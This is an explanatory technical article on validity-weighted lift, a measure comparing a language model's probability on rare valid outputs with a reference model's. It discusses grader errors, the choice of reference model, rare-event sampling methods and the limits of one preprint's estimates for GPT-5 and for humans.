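# Validity-weighted lift: comparing a language model with a reference model, and the bias that learned validity classifiers introduce

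## What validity-weighted lift measures

Validity-weighted lift compares two language models on the same prompt. It measures how much more probability one model gives to valid outputs that the other rarely produces. An output is valid if it meets the conditions of its task. For example, an answer to a question must be true, and a program must pass its tests. The measure weights each output by a validity score, so an answer can count without matching an answer key. Chattopadhyay introduced it in a June 2026 preprint as part of a proposal for measuring intelligence.

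A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and drawing one of them. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of the words or pieces drawn. A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it gives to all the outputs it could write.

### Why an answer key is not enough

The usual automatic test, exact match, counts a model's output as correct if it matches an entry in a list of accepted answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that the completeness of this list limits the quality of the test. A list can be complete for the year of a battle, but nobody can write a complete one for an explanation or a plan, because the same content can be worded in too many ways and the task often has several right answers.

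Even short free-text answers can be marked wrong when they are correct. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on current Australian clinical policy, had eleven items with free-text keys. Models often gave the correct answer and failed, for example by writing "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or by using a different kind of dash in a number range. When *AusClinBench* converted one item to a choice from a list, the share of models that answered it correctly without seeing the policy text rose from 0% to 96%, or 27 of 28 models. The increase alone does not show whether the models had known the answer and worded it differently or the list made the question easier. A list does not make every item easy, though. On another converted item, 13 of the 28 models chose wrongly even when they were given the governing clause.

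Even with a better grader, a high score would not show what a model adds, since a much simpler model may give the same obvious answers to most of the prompts. Validity-weighted lift therefore compares the model with a reference model and counts only the valid outputs that the reference seldom produces.

### Models, graders and their errors

Validity-weighted lift compares a language model G, the evaluated model, with a reference model. For a given prompt, G has output distribution $P_G$ and the reference model has output distribution $P_0$. The reference model may be a smaller or older language model, or something as simple as a table of how often words follow one another. The choice of reference model can change the result a great deal.

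A grader assigns each output a validity score $v$ from 0 to 1. For some tasks the grader can be a program, such as a test suite for code or a checker for formal proofs. For others it may be a classifier (a model trained on examples of valid and invalid outputs), a language model used as a judge, or a person. A test suite gives only 0 or 1, while a classifier may give a value in between, such as 0.8. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the outputs with that score are valid.

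A grader can reject valid outputs or accept invalid ones. Its sensitivity is the share of valid outputs it accepts, so a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 rejects 10% of valid outputs. Its false positive rate is the share of invalid outputs it accepts. Exact match with a correct answer key has a false positive rate close to zero, but its sensitivity can be very low on open-ended tasks. A lenient judge has a high false positive rate instead.

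How well a language model grades answers depends on whether it has a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared several grading methods with human grading on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The models under test answered without seeing the multiple-choice options. A language model that had the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as they agreed with one another, while language models without one agreed with them poorly. Grading with a reference answer solves the problem of one right answer having many wordings. It helps less when a prompt has many different right answers, because a single reference answer covers only a few of them.

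### The formula

Take a prompt $y$ and a possible output $x$. The output receives a weight:

$$w(x,y) = \begin{cases} v(x,y) & \text{if } 0 < P_0(x \mid y) < q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the rarity threshold, the reference probability below which an output counts as rare. The weight is the validity score for rare outputs and zero for all others. The formula also requires a reference probability above zero, so an output that the reference model cannot produce has weight zero, whatever its validity score.

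The weighted mass under the reference model is $Z_0 = \sum_x w(x,y)\,P_0(x \mid y)$: multiply each output's weight by its reference probability and add up the products. Validity-weighted lift is the difference between the two models' weighted masses, relative to that of the reference:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_x w(x,y)\,\bigl(P_G(x \mid y) - P_0(x \mid y)\bigr)}{Z_0}$$

The numerator splits into two sums. The second of them is $Z_0$ itself, so it contributes exactly minus one:

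$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_x w(x,y)\,P_G(x \mid y)}{\sum_x w(x,y)\,P_0(x \mid y)} - 1 = \frac{\text{average weight of outputs from the evaluated model}}{\text{average weight of outputs from the reference model}} - 1$$

The form with averages is useful in practice because it doesn't require listing every possible output. A tester can draw outputs from each model, grade them, look up their reference probabilities and divide the evaluated model's average by the reference model's. The reference model's average is hard to estimate because the outputs that matter are, by definition, rare in its samples. The result of the division is the lift ratio, and subtracting 1 gives the lift. A lift ratio of 3 means that the evaluated model puts three times as much weighted probability on rare valid outputs as the reference model does, so the lift is 2.

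If the grader gives only 0 or 1, the weights select the set of outputs that are both rare and valid. Let $\delta$ be the reference model's total probability for that set. The lift is the evaluated model's total probability for the same set, divided by $\delta$, minus one. Chattopadhyay starts from this version and introduces the weighted version for tasks where validity comes in degrees.

The lift is lowest, at −1, when the evaluated model gives no probability to any output with a positive weight. A lift of zero means that the two models' weighted masses are equal, though the models may still differ in which rare valid outputs they favour. Because no weight exceeds 1, the evaluated model's weighted mass cannot exceed 1 either, so the lift is at most $1/Z_0 - 1$. This maximum is 24 when the reference mass $Z_0$ is 0.04, and 9,999 when it is 0.0001.

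This makes lifts from different prompts hard to compare. Chattopadhyay takes the plain average of the lifts over a set of prompts, so a single prompt with a tiny reference mass can dominate the result. If 99 prompts have a lift of 1 and one has a lift of 9,999, the average is about 101, which isn't close to the lift of any prompt in the set.

### An example with five outputs

Suppose the prompt is "Why is summer warmer than winter in Europe?" and the two models can give only five answers. The probabilities in this example are invented.

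| Output | Kind | Reference model | Evaluated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The Earth's axis leans, and Europe leans towards the Sun in summer." | Valid and common | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B. "Sunlight strikes the ground more steeply in summer." | Valid and in the answer key | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| C. "In summer the Sun's rays arrive closer to the vertical." | Valid, but worded differently from the key | 0.02 | 0.25 |
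| D. "The Earth's axis leans further over in summer than in winter." | Fluent and false | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| E. "The Earth is nearer to the Sun in summer." | A common mistake | 0.25 | 0.10 |

An output counts as rare if its reference probability is below 0.05. Only B, C and D are rare, so A and E have weight zero and their grades don't affect the result.

With exact match as the grader, only B counts. The evaluated model gives B a probability of 0.05 and the reference model gives it 0.02. The ratio is 2.5 and the lift is 1.5.

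A grader that judges validity correctly gives B and C a score of 1 and D a score of 0. The evaluated model's weighted mass is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, and the reference model's is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The ratio is 7.5, so the lift is 6.5. Exact match missed most of this lift because the evaluated model's gain is mostly in C, which is not in the answer key and where its probability is 12.5 times the reference model's. The key covers half of the reference model's probability on rare valid answers but only a sixth of the evaluated model's.

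If the grader gives D, which reads well, an uncertain score of 0.5, half of D's probability enters each sum. The evaluated model's mass rises by 0.15, to 0.45, while the reference model's rises by only 0.005, to 0.045. The ratio becomes 10 and the lift 9.0.

| Grader | Weighted mass, evaluated model | Weighted mass, reference model | Lift ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
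| Correct validity scores | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Correct except that D scores 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 10 | 9.0 |

Mistakenly giving half credit to one output, D, adds 2.5 to the lift, which is more than the whole lift under exact match. The effect is this large because the evaluated model produces D thirty times as often as the reference model does, so nearly all of the mistaken credit goes to the numerator.

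A plain measure of difference between the models would not do, because it also counts differences on invalid outputs. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all outputs of $P_G \log(P_G/P_0)$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. In the example it is about 1.35 (with natural logarithms), and the largest contribution, 1.02, comes from D, the false answer. Chattopadhyay proves that a given positive lift on a set of rare valid outputs requires at least a certain divergence, which is about 0.38 for the correct grader here. But a large divergence does not imply positive lift, because a model can move far from its reference by writing nonsense.

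### Origin and standing

Chattopadhyay's preprint defines intelligence in general, not only for language models, as the power to make otherwise rare futures likely, provided that they remain valid under the rules of the domain. A gas left to itself has a lift of zero, because it is its own reference. Simple feedback controllers have lifts of 1 to 99. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones, has a lift of around 10 to the power 3,146 in one calculation. The preprint treats language models as generators of text, and validity-weighted lift applies the general idea to them.

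For practical use, the preprint describes a classifier, trained on valid and invalid pairs of prompt and output, that would supply the validity score. Chattopadhyay does not compute a lift with one. The preprint's figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, comes from a different calculation. It starts from an estimate that English has about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable sentences of roughly 3 to 20 words, and assumes that ten million of these are of exemplary quality. A reference model that chose evenly among all the sentences would produce an exemplary one with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The preprint assumes that an expert human produces one nearly every time, which gives a lift ratio of 5 × 10¹⁴. GPT-5's prose was slightly more predictable than the books in Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts, with 0.74 bits of information per character against 0.77. Over 100 characters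 the difference is 3 bits, or a factor of eight, so GPT-5's ratio is an eighth of the expert's, 6.25 × 10¹³.

No grader assessed any sentences for this calculation. The human figure is the maximum possible value because the calculation assumes that all of the human's probability falls on the exemplary set. The discount for GPT-5 is based on predictability rather than validity, and a text can be more predictable than a Victorian novel without containing more errors. The discount also depends on the assumed sentence length, and would rise from a factor of eight to 64 for a sentence of 200 characters. Chattopadhyay asks readers to treat the raw figure only as an order of magnitude. Even then, it is not evidence of how the classifier-based measure would behave.

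The preprint also predicts that the lift should peak at an intermediate temperature. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible words. At low temperature, outputs should be valid but ordinary, and at high temperature they should be unusual but often invalid. A laboratory could test this prediction, but the preprint reports no measurement of it.

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018) contains an earlier version of part of the idea. It gives an algorithm that learns to generate outputs while keeping the invalid share near a set limit, and that also handles partly valid outputs, scored between 0 and 1. That work limits what a single model produces, while Chattopadhyay's version adds the rarity condition and divides by a reference model's own mass. As of October 2026, the measure in this form comes from one preprint, and no independent group appears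 to have applied it or published a critique. A reader can find the formula useful for comparing models without accepting that it measures intelligence.

### Lift and uplift

Lift is easy to confuse with uplift, a term from research on how AI affects what people can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most common meaning of uplift as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. The guidelines avoid using the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Safety researchers often want to know whether a model would help someone cause harm, for example with a chemical or biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in that field, describes the usual study design, in which one group of participants has access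 to AI tools and a control group does not, though the control group often has basic internet access.

Validity-weighted lift compares two output distributions and involves people only if they serve as graders. It can therefore differ from uplift, which measures how much a model helps people. Two strong models with nearly the same output distribution have a lift close to zero relative to each other, yet each might bring a large uplift to people who had no model before. A model may also have a very large lift over a table of word frequencies but bring no uplift, because people could have found the same answers with a search engine or cannot carry out what the answers describe.

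## The reference model, the rarity threshold and the sampling they require

The reference model's probabilities determine which outputs are rare and also make up the denominator of validity-weighted lift. Changing the reference model, or only its settings, can change the lift by many orders of magnitude even if the evaluated model stays the same.

### Choosing the reference model

Chattopadhyay (2026), in the preprint *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, lists several possible references. The simplest is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. The list also includes a language model that ignores the prompt, a smaller language model, and a fixed decoding policy (a set rule for choosing words from a model's probabilities). Chattopadhyay warns that a poor reference can inflate or suppress the lift, but doesn't say which reference suits which purpose.

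The table below uses the five answers about summer from the previous section to show how large the effect can be. It keeps the evaluated model, the correct validity scores and the cutoff of 0.05, and changes only the reference. The base model is the evaluated model before its last stage of training. It gives answer A a probability of 0.50, B 0.06 and C 0.04. The n-gram model spreads its probability over a vast number of other strings and gives each of the three valid answers 2 × 10⁻²⁰. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

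| Reference | Rare valid answers | Evaluated model's mass | Reference mass | Lift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | B, C | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 |
| Base model | C | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.25 |
| n-gram model | A, B, C | 0.60 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁹ |

With the n-gram model as the reference, even the obvious answer A is rare, so most of the lift comes from writing coherent English. With the base model as the reference, B is just above the rarity cutoff and is excluded. The lift ratio is close to the one for the smaller model, but it covers a different set of answers.

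Researchers already use base models as references when they study reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program has checked. They usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that on puzzles about counting legs, ProRL, a model trained this way, solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. If every correct output counted as rare, the single-attempt figures would give a lift ratio of 7, even though the base model solved more of the questions with more attempts. A high lift over a base model therefore doesn't show that training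 added abilities the base model lacked.

Small reversals of this kind can be noise. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine publicly released models against their base models at the usual limits on response length. The statistical standard required both a gain at few attempts and a loss at many. Only one model met it, and only narrowly, and that model failed after a correction for multiple tests.

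Yang also found that the length limit alone could change the result of the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its responses, against 12.2% for DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. Unfinished responses without a final answer counted as wrong. At 32,000 tokens, the shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. On the same 1,000 prompts, DeepScaleR did not do worse than the base model at many attempts under the 8,000-token limit. It did worse at 16,000 tokens, but the difference had statistical support only at 32,000. In a lift calculation, a tight limit would lower the reference model's valid mass and could raise the lift even if the evaluated model had not improved.

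Even two copies of one model can show lift if they use different decoding policies. In *LatticeBridge*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) ran a small model on 993 tasks from CommonGen, which asks for a sentence that includes given concepts. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, never included all the required phrases, and neither did the best of 16 sampled sentences. A search that kept 96 partial sentences and favoured those closer to meeting the requirements succeeded on 75.8% of the tasks.

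Greedy decoding cannot serve as a reference. It gives one output a probability of 1 and every other output 0, so no output has a reference probability between zero and the cutoff. This makes the lift's denominator zero, so the lift is undefined.

### Two ways to define rare

The formula in the previous section sets a cutoff on each output's probability. Chattopadhyay's main definition instead fixes the total reference probability of the rare valid set. The tester chooses this total, δ, such as 0.01, and adds valid outputs to the set, starting with the least probable, until their reference probabilities add up to δ. If the last output would overshoot, the tester can include it at random, with a probability that makes the expected total equal δ. The cutoff then depends on both δ and the prompt.

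A fixed mass gives every prompt the same maximum lift, 1/δ − 1, which is 99 when δ is 0.01, whereas under a fixed cutoff the maximum depends on how much valid probability lies below the cutoff. To apply the fixed mass, a tester could draw 10,000 outputs from the reference model, grade them, rank the valid ones by reference probability and place the cutoff just above the hundredth-lowest. The true mass below that cutoff would be about 0.01, with a relative error of roughly 10%.

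This method fails on prompts that are very hard for the reference model. If the reference model's total probability of giving a valid output is below δ, no rare valid set of mass δ exists. The tester must then choose a smaller δ or drop the prompt, and dropping it removes a case where the evaluated model may improve most on the reference model.

Both rules treat each wording as a separate output. In the summer example, B and C give the same explanation in different words. At a cutoff of 0.03, each would count as rare, although their shared explanation has a reference probability of 0.04. Chattopadhyay's general definition groups outcomes into cells, so a tester could group answers by meaning. That would require another grader to decide which answers mean the same thing, and this grader would make its own errors.

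### Long outputs and impossible outputs

A fixed probability cutoff stops separating rare outputs from common ones as outputs get longer, because each added token makes an output less probable. Even if a reference model gives each token a probability as high as 0.8, an output of 100 tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nearly every paragraph, however bland, therefore falls below any ordinary cutoff.

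Once every output counts as rare, the weights are the validity scores, and the lift becomes the relative change in average validity. Suppose 60% of the reference model's outputs are valid and 90% of the evaluated model's are. The lift is 0.9/0.6 − 1 = 0.5, and it could not exceed 0.67 even if every output from the evaluated model were valid. This may be useful for comparing accuracy, but it no longer measures whether the evaluated model gives answers that the reference model seldom gives.

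Fixing the mass solves this problem because the cutoff moves down as outputs get longer. But it can create another problem when answers vary in length, because the least probable valid answers tend to be the longest. Chattopadhyay's formulas for text avoid this by assuming outputs of equal length. A tester with real answers could limit the comparison to answers of similar length.

At the other extreme, an output with a reference probability of exactly zero gets no credit, however good it is. Truncated decoding in the reference model can easily produce zeros because it discards improbable tokens before each draw. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 0.95. If any token in an answer is discarded, the whole answer has zero probability under that reference. An n-gram model also assigns zero probability to word sequences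 missing from its training text, unless the tester reserves some probability for them.

The rule makes the lift jump when a reference probability falls to zero. In the summer example, lowering the reference probability of C from 0.02 to 0.0001 and moving the difference to A would raise the lift ratio from 7.5 to about 15. Lowering C's probability to zero would cut the ratio to 2.5, because C would no longer count. A tester can avoid this by calculating reference probabilities and drawing reference samples without truncation.

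### How far the evaluated model must move

The previous section mentioned that a given lift requires a minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Let $p$ be the evaluated model's probability for the rare valid set, so that $p = \delta(1 + \text{lift})$. Chattopadhyay's bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_G \parallel P_0) \ge p\log\frac{p}{\delta} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\delta}$$

The right-hand side is the divergence that remains after sorting all outputs into two groups, the rare valid ones and the rest. This grouping can only hide differences between the two models, so the full divergence is at least as large.

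A large lift can require little divergence. If δ is 0.001, a lift of 99 raises the set's probability to 0.1, and the minimum divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The maximum lift of 999 requires a divergence of at least 6.9.

The bound can help catch mistakes in the sampling or the probabilities. If a tester measures a divergence of 0.1 between a trained model and its base model, and δ is 0.001, the lift cannot exceed about 36, so a reported lift of 99 would point to such a mistake. The bound cannot reveal a bad grader, because it holds for any set of outputs, valid or not. It is also uninformative if the evaluated model can write an output to which the reference model assigns zero probability, since the divergence is then infinite.

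### Estimating the two masses

In the simplest method, the tester draws outputs from both models and takes the share of each sample that is both rare and valid. With a grader that gives only 0 or 1, the relative standard error of the reference mass $Z_0$ after $N$ draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-Z_0}{N Z_0}}$$

If the reference model produces a rare valid output with probability 0.04, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes 2,400 draws. A probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 draws, which yield about 100 rare valid outputs, and a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million. The evaluated model needs far fewer draws if it produces these outputs more often, and most of the sampling is then from the reference model. Each draw must also be graded, and at a probability of 0.001 the grader's false positive rate must be below about 0.001 for valid outputs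 to outnumber false positives.

Small samples give unstable ratios. If rare valid outputs have a true mass of 0.001, a tester who takes 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of finding none, which leaves the denominator of the lift ratio at zero. Finding one gives the correct mass, but finding two doubles the estimate and halves the ratio. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that the number of draws needed to see a rare event once typically grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Even very large samples give imprecise estimates when an event is rare enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes benchmark probabilities based on about 4.3 billion runs of a model. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, about four hits are expected in that many runs, and the relative error is 48%.

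Importance weighting can reduce the number of draws. The tester samples from the evaluated model, which produces the rare valid outputs more often, and multiplies each weight by the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$Z_0 = \sum_x P_G(x \mid y)\, w(x,y)\, \frac{P_0(x \mid y)}{P_G(x \mid y)}$$

In the summer example with the smaller language model as reference, estimating the reference mass to within 10% would take 500 draws from the evaluated model, compared with 2,400 draws directly from the reference model. The same 500 draws can also be used to estimate the evaluated model's own mass.

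The method fails when the evaluated model has stopped producing some of the reference model's valid outputs. Yang reports that a base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL, the model after training, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. If all correct outputs count as rare, the estimated lifts are 6.5 and −1. On the second problem, weighting ProRL's outputs would also give an estimate of zero for the base model's mass, although direct sampling found 14 correct answers. If the evaluated model has lost only some of the valid outputs, the weighted estimate tends to miss part of the denominator and overstate the lift.

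Long outputs make the weights unstable, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. If two models differ by 10% in the same direction on each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000. A few outputs can then determine the whole estimate.

Both methods need a reference model that can score any given text, because deciding whether an output is rare requires its reference probability, even when the evaluated model wrote it. A closed model that returns only its own text therefore cannot be the reference model. The evaluated model can be closed under direct sampling, which needs only its outputs, whereas importance weighting needs the probabilities of both models.

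### Sampling methods for rare outputs

Safety researchers have developed several methods for measuring how often a model produces harmful outputs. These methods could also estimate a small reference mass with fewer draws than direct sampling, because the calculation is the same for any event that a grader can recognise. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling estimates from 1,000 draws agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 draws on most of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark.

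In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model so that it produces the rare event more often, then use importance weights to estimate the event's probability under the original model. They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the simplest setting, where the text had to contain particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, even with training included. However, with 128 draws per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for the smaller model was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A lift that used such an estimate as its denominator could be wrong by the same factor.

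Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid training an altered model. Their October 2026 method works as follows:

- The original model starts a fixed number of outputs, each with an equal share of the total weight.
- At set points, the method pauses and groups the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to end in the rare event.
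- It copies outputs in small groups and discards some in large groups, so that each group continues with about the same number. Each group keeps its total weight and divides it equally among its members.
- At the end, the weights of the outputs in which the event occurred add up to the estimated probability.

The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, but poor groups make it very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic continuations of a children's story by a 33-million-parameter model, with 14,336 samples per run. Grouping at random was 0.18 times as efficient as direct sampling, and 91% of the runs found no toxic story. Grouping by the toxicity score of the unfinished text was 0.38 times as efficient. The best variant, which grouped outputs first by the model's internal activations and later by the toxicity score, was 2.16 times as efficient.

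That gain is modest for an event with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching a 10% relative error would still take about 3.7 million samples, instead of 8 million. Liu and colleagues also report that the average over 40 runs of the best variant was within 4.2% of the direct estimate. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the direct estimate is based on about 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 samples, which gives it a relative error of about 28%.

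On StrongREJECT, with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per run, the method estimated the probability of harmful answers about illegal goods at 0.0031, compared with a direct estimate of 0.0025. The method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gave 0.0057. These are averages of five runs, and the direct estimate is based on about 25 harmful answers.

The weighted ensemble also lets a tester keep the samples and grade them again if the definition of the event changes. This matters for lift because someone who corrects a validity classifier could reuse old samples from the reference model. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability about sevenfold. Estimates from their reused samples stayed within 15% of the direct estimate, while two methods based on altered sampling were off by about 60%. The best variants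 of the weighted ensemble need access to the model's internal activations, but the method can run without them.

Some techniques find rare outputs without measuring their probability. Alpay and Kilictas call one step in their CommonGen search a way of allocating effort, because it changes the estimate when the number of partial sentences is limited. The search can show that the model can write a valid sentence, but the search's success rate is not the model's own probability of writing one.

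### Averaging over prompts

Prompts with a tiny reference mass can dominate a plain average of lifts, and their estimates are also the least reliable. Suppose the reference masses for three prompts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.00001, and the evaluated model's masses are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.01. The lift ratios are 2, 2 and 1,000, which average about 335, even though the evaluated model gives a rare valid answer to the third prompt only once in 100 attempts.

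Dividing the total evaluated mass by the total reference mass gives 2.05 instead, but this gives the third prompt almost no weight. The geometric mean, about 16, limits the influence of extreme ratios but becomes zero if any prompt has a ratio of zero, as with the competition problem that ProRL no longer solved. Where the reference model has enough valid outputs, using the same reference mass for every prompt removes most of the difficulty. Otherwise, a report should give the individual masses as well as the average.

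More prompts don't solve the problem by themselves. Yang found that adding prompts improved comparisons of pass@k much more than drawing extra responses for each prompt did. But no single prompt can dominate a difference in pass@k, because that difference always lies between −1 and 1, while a lift ratio has no such limit.

### The GPT-5 and human estimates

Chattopadhyay's lift ratios of 6.25 × 10¹³ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10¹⁴ for expert humans avoid these sampling problems because they are based on assumed sentence counts and the predictability of text.

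The human ratio depends on the assumed total of ten million exemplary sentences, which Chattopadhyay gets from 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. A total of one million would raise the ratio to 5 × 10¹⁵, and a total of 100 million would lower it to 5 × 10¹³. GPT-5's ratio would change in proportion. The choice of reference matters much more. If the reference were a language model that wrote an exemplary sentence once in a million attempts, instead of an even choice among all interpretable sentences, the human ratio could not exceed one million.

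GPT-5's position relative to humans depends on the gap of 0.03 bits per character between its prose and the books. The gap is part of an exponent, so small changes in it have large effects.

| Assumption | Human figure divided by GPT-5's | GPT-5 lift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 | 6.25 × 10¹³ |
| Gap of 0.02 bits, possible within rounding | 4 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gap of 0.04 bits, possible within rounding | 16 | 3.1 × 10¹³ |
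| 50 characters instead of 100 | 2.8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 200 characters instead of 100 | 64 | 7.8 × 10¹² |

Using medians instead of means also gives a gap of 0.04 bits. The entropy figures come from 197 GPT-5 texts and 4,341 books, and individual texts vary widely. The standard deviation among the GPT-5 texts is 0.08 bits per character, which is a factor of 256 over 100 characters.

The formula also contains an error term for short texts and for the weak link between predictability and exemplary quality. Chattopadhyay sets this term to zero without estimating it. An error of 3 bits in the right direction would remove the whole difference between GPT-5 and humans.

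A larger problem is that the formula can give probabilities above 1. It starts from the assumed human probability of about 1 and adjusts it for the difference in entropy. If GPT-5's text had measured 0.80 bits per character instead of 0.74, the formula would have put its probability of writing an exemplary sentence at 8. Raising the temperature increases entropy, so it would raise GPT-5's estimated lift even if the text became nonsense.

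## Scoring validity instead of exact match

The estimates for GPT-5 and humans used no grader, but a lift calculated from actual outputs needs one. The simplest is exact match.

### What a correct final answer can hide

Exact match rejects valid answers that are worded differently from the key, and it can accept bad solutions because it ignores everything before the final answer.

A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, concerns a regular octagon with each corner red or blue at random. It asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. The correct probability is 115/256. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, print a solution by the language model Qwen2.5-32B, which counts the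 suitable colourings separately for each number of blue corners:

| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the errors cancel. In another solution, the model uses a wrong formula for the volume of a tetrahedron and doesn't finish the calculation, but still gives the correct answer, 104. Exact match gives both solutions a score of 1.

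Whether an output is valid depends on the task. If it gives the right number but doesn't show how to get it, someone who needs only the number can use it, but a student who wants to learn the method can't. Chattopadhyay lists several criteria, including grammatical form, coherence, factual consistency and relevance to the task. The tester must choose the criterion and be able to apply it to both models' outputs.

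### Programs as graders

Chattopadhyay suggests parsers, unit tests and proof checkers as alternatives to a trained classifier. A proof checker verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. It accepts practically no invalid proofs, but the formal statement may differ from the theorem the tester intended. If the translation adds an assumption, the model may have proved an easier theorem. A proof checker also can't grade a proof in ordinary prose until someone formalises it.

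Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can pass incorrect code. For example, if a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use only the lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 9), a function that returns the last number passes. Tests can also be too strict. A test that requires a particular error message the task never mentioned will reject correct functions. Even good tests check only how code behaves, and a project's maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project.

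Programs that check mathematical answers can reject many correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites an earlier finding that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker marked incorrect were correct.

The 38% figure is a share of the rejected responses, so it doesn't give the checker's sensitivity. Suppose the checker rejects 500 of 1,000 responses and everything it accepts is correct. If 38% of the rejected responses are correct, it has rejected 190 correct responses, and its sensitivity is 500/690, or 72%. If it rejects only 100 of 1,000, it has rejected 38 correct responses, and its sensitivity is 96%. The checker could therefore have a much lower sensitivity on a weak reference model's responses than on a strong evaluated model's, even if the figure is 38% for both.

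### Language models as judges

A language model can grade work that no program can check, usually using a list of criteria called a rubric. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to judge solutions to mathematics problems. They instructed it to check each solution step by step for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no to whether the reasoning was sound.

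The judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution, so Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each one and reported results under three voting rules. The table below shows how the rules would differ for a hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of sound solutions and 30% of flawed ones in a single run.

| Rule for accepting a solution | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
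| At least one yes | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| At least two yes | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Three yes | 72.9% | 2.7% |

The calculation assumes that the errors in the three runs are independent. If the judge overlooks the same flaw every time, it accepts the solution under all three rules, so repeating the judgment does not help.

A rubric can also produce a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of criteria that an output meets. A score of 0.8 then means that the output met four out of five criteria, not that it has an 80% chance of being valid. The lift formula accepts either kind of score, but partial credit can add up across answers that are of no use. For example, five equally probable answers that each meet one of five criteria contribute as much in total as one answer that meets all five and has the same probability as each of them.

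### Training a classifier

Chattopadhyay's recipe for a learned grader has four steps:

1. Collect valid pairs of prompt and output, and a second set of invalid, corrupted or adversarial outputs (outputs meant to fool a grader).
2. Train a calibrated classifier that gives each pair a score from 0 to 1.
3. Choose a validity cutoff and treat every output that reaches it as valid.
4. Choose the rarity threshold so that the rare outputs among these have a total reference probability of δ.

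A tester can also skip the cutoff and use the score itself as the weight. The preprint says the classifier may combine grammar, relevance and entailment (whether one statement follows from another), but doesn't specify how to corrupt the outputs, how many to include, how to calibrate the classifier or where to put the cutoff.

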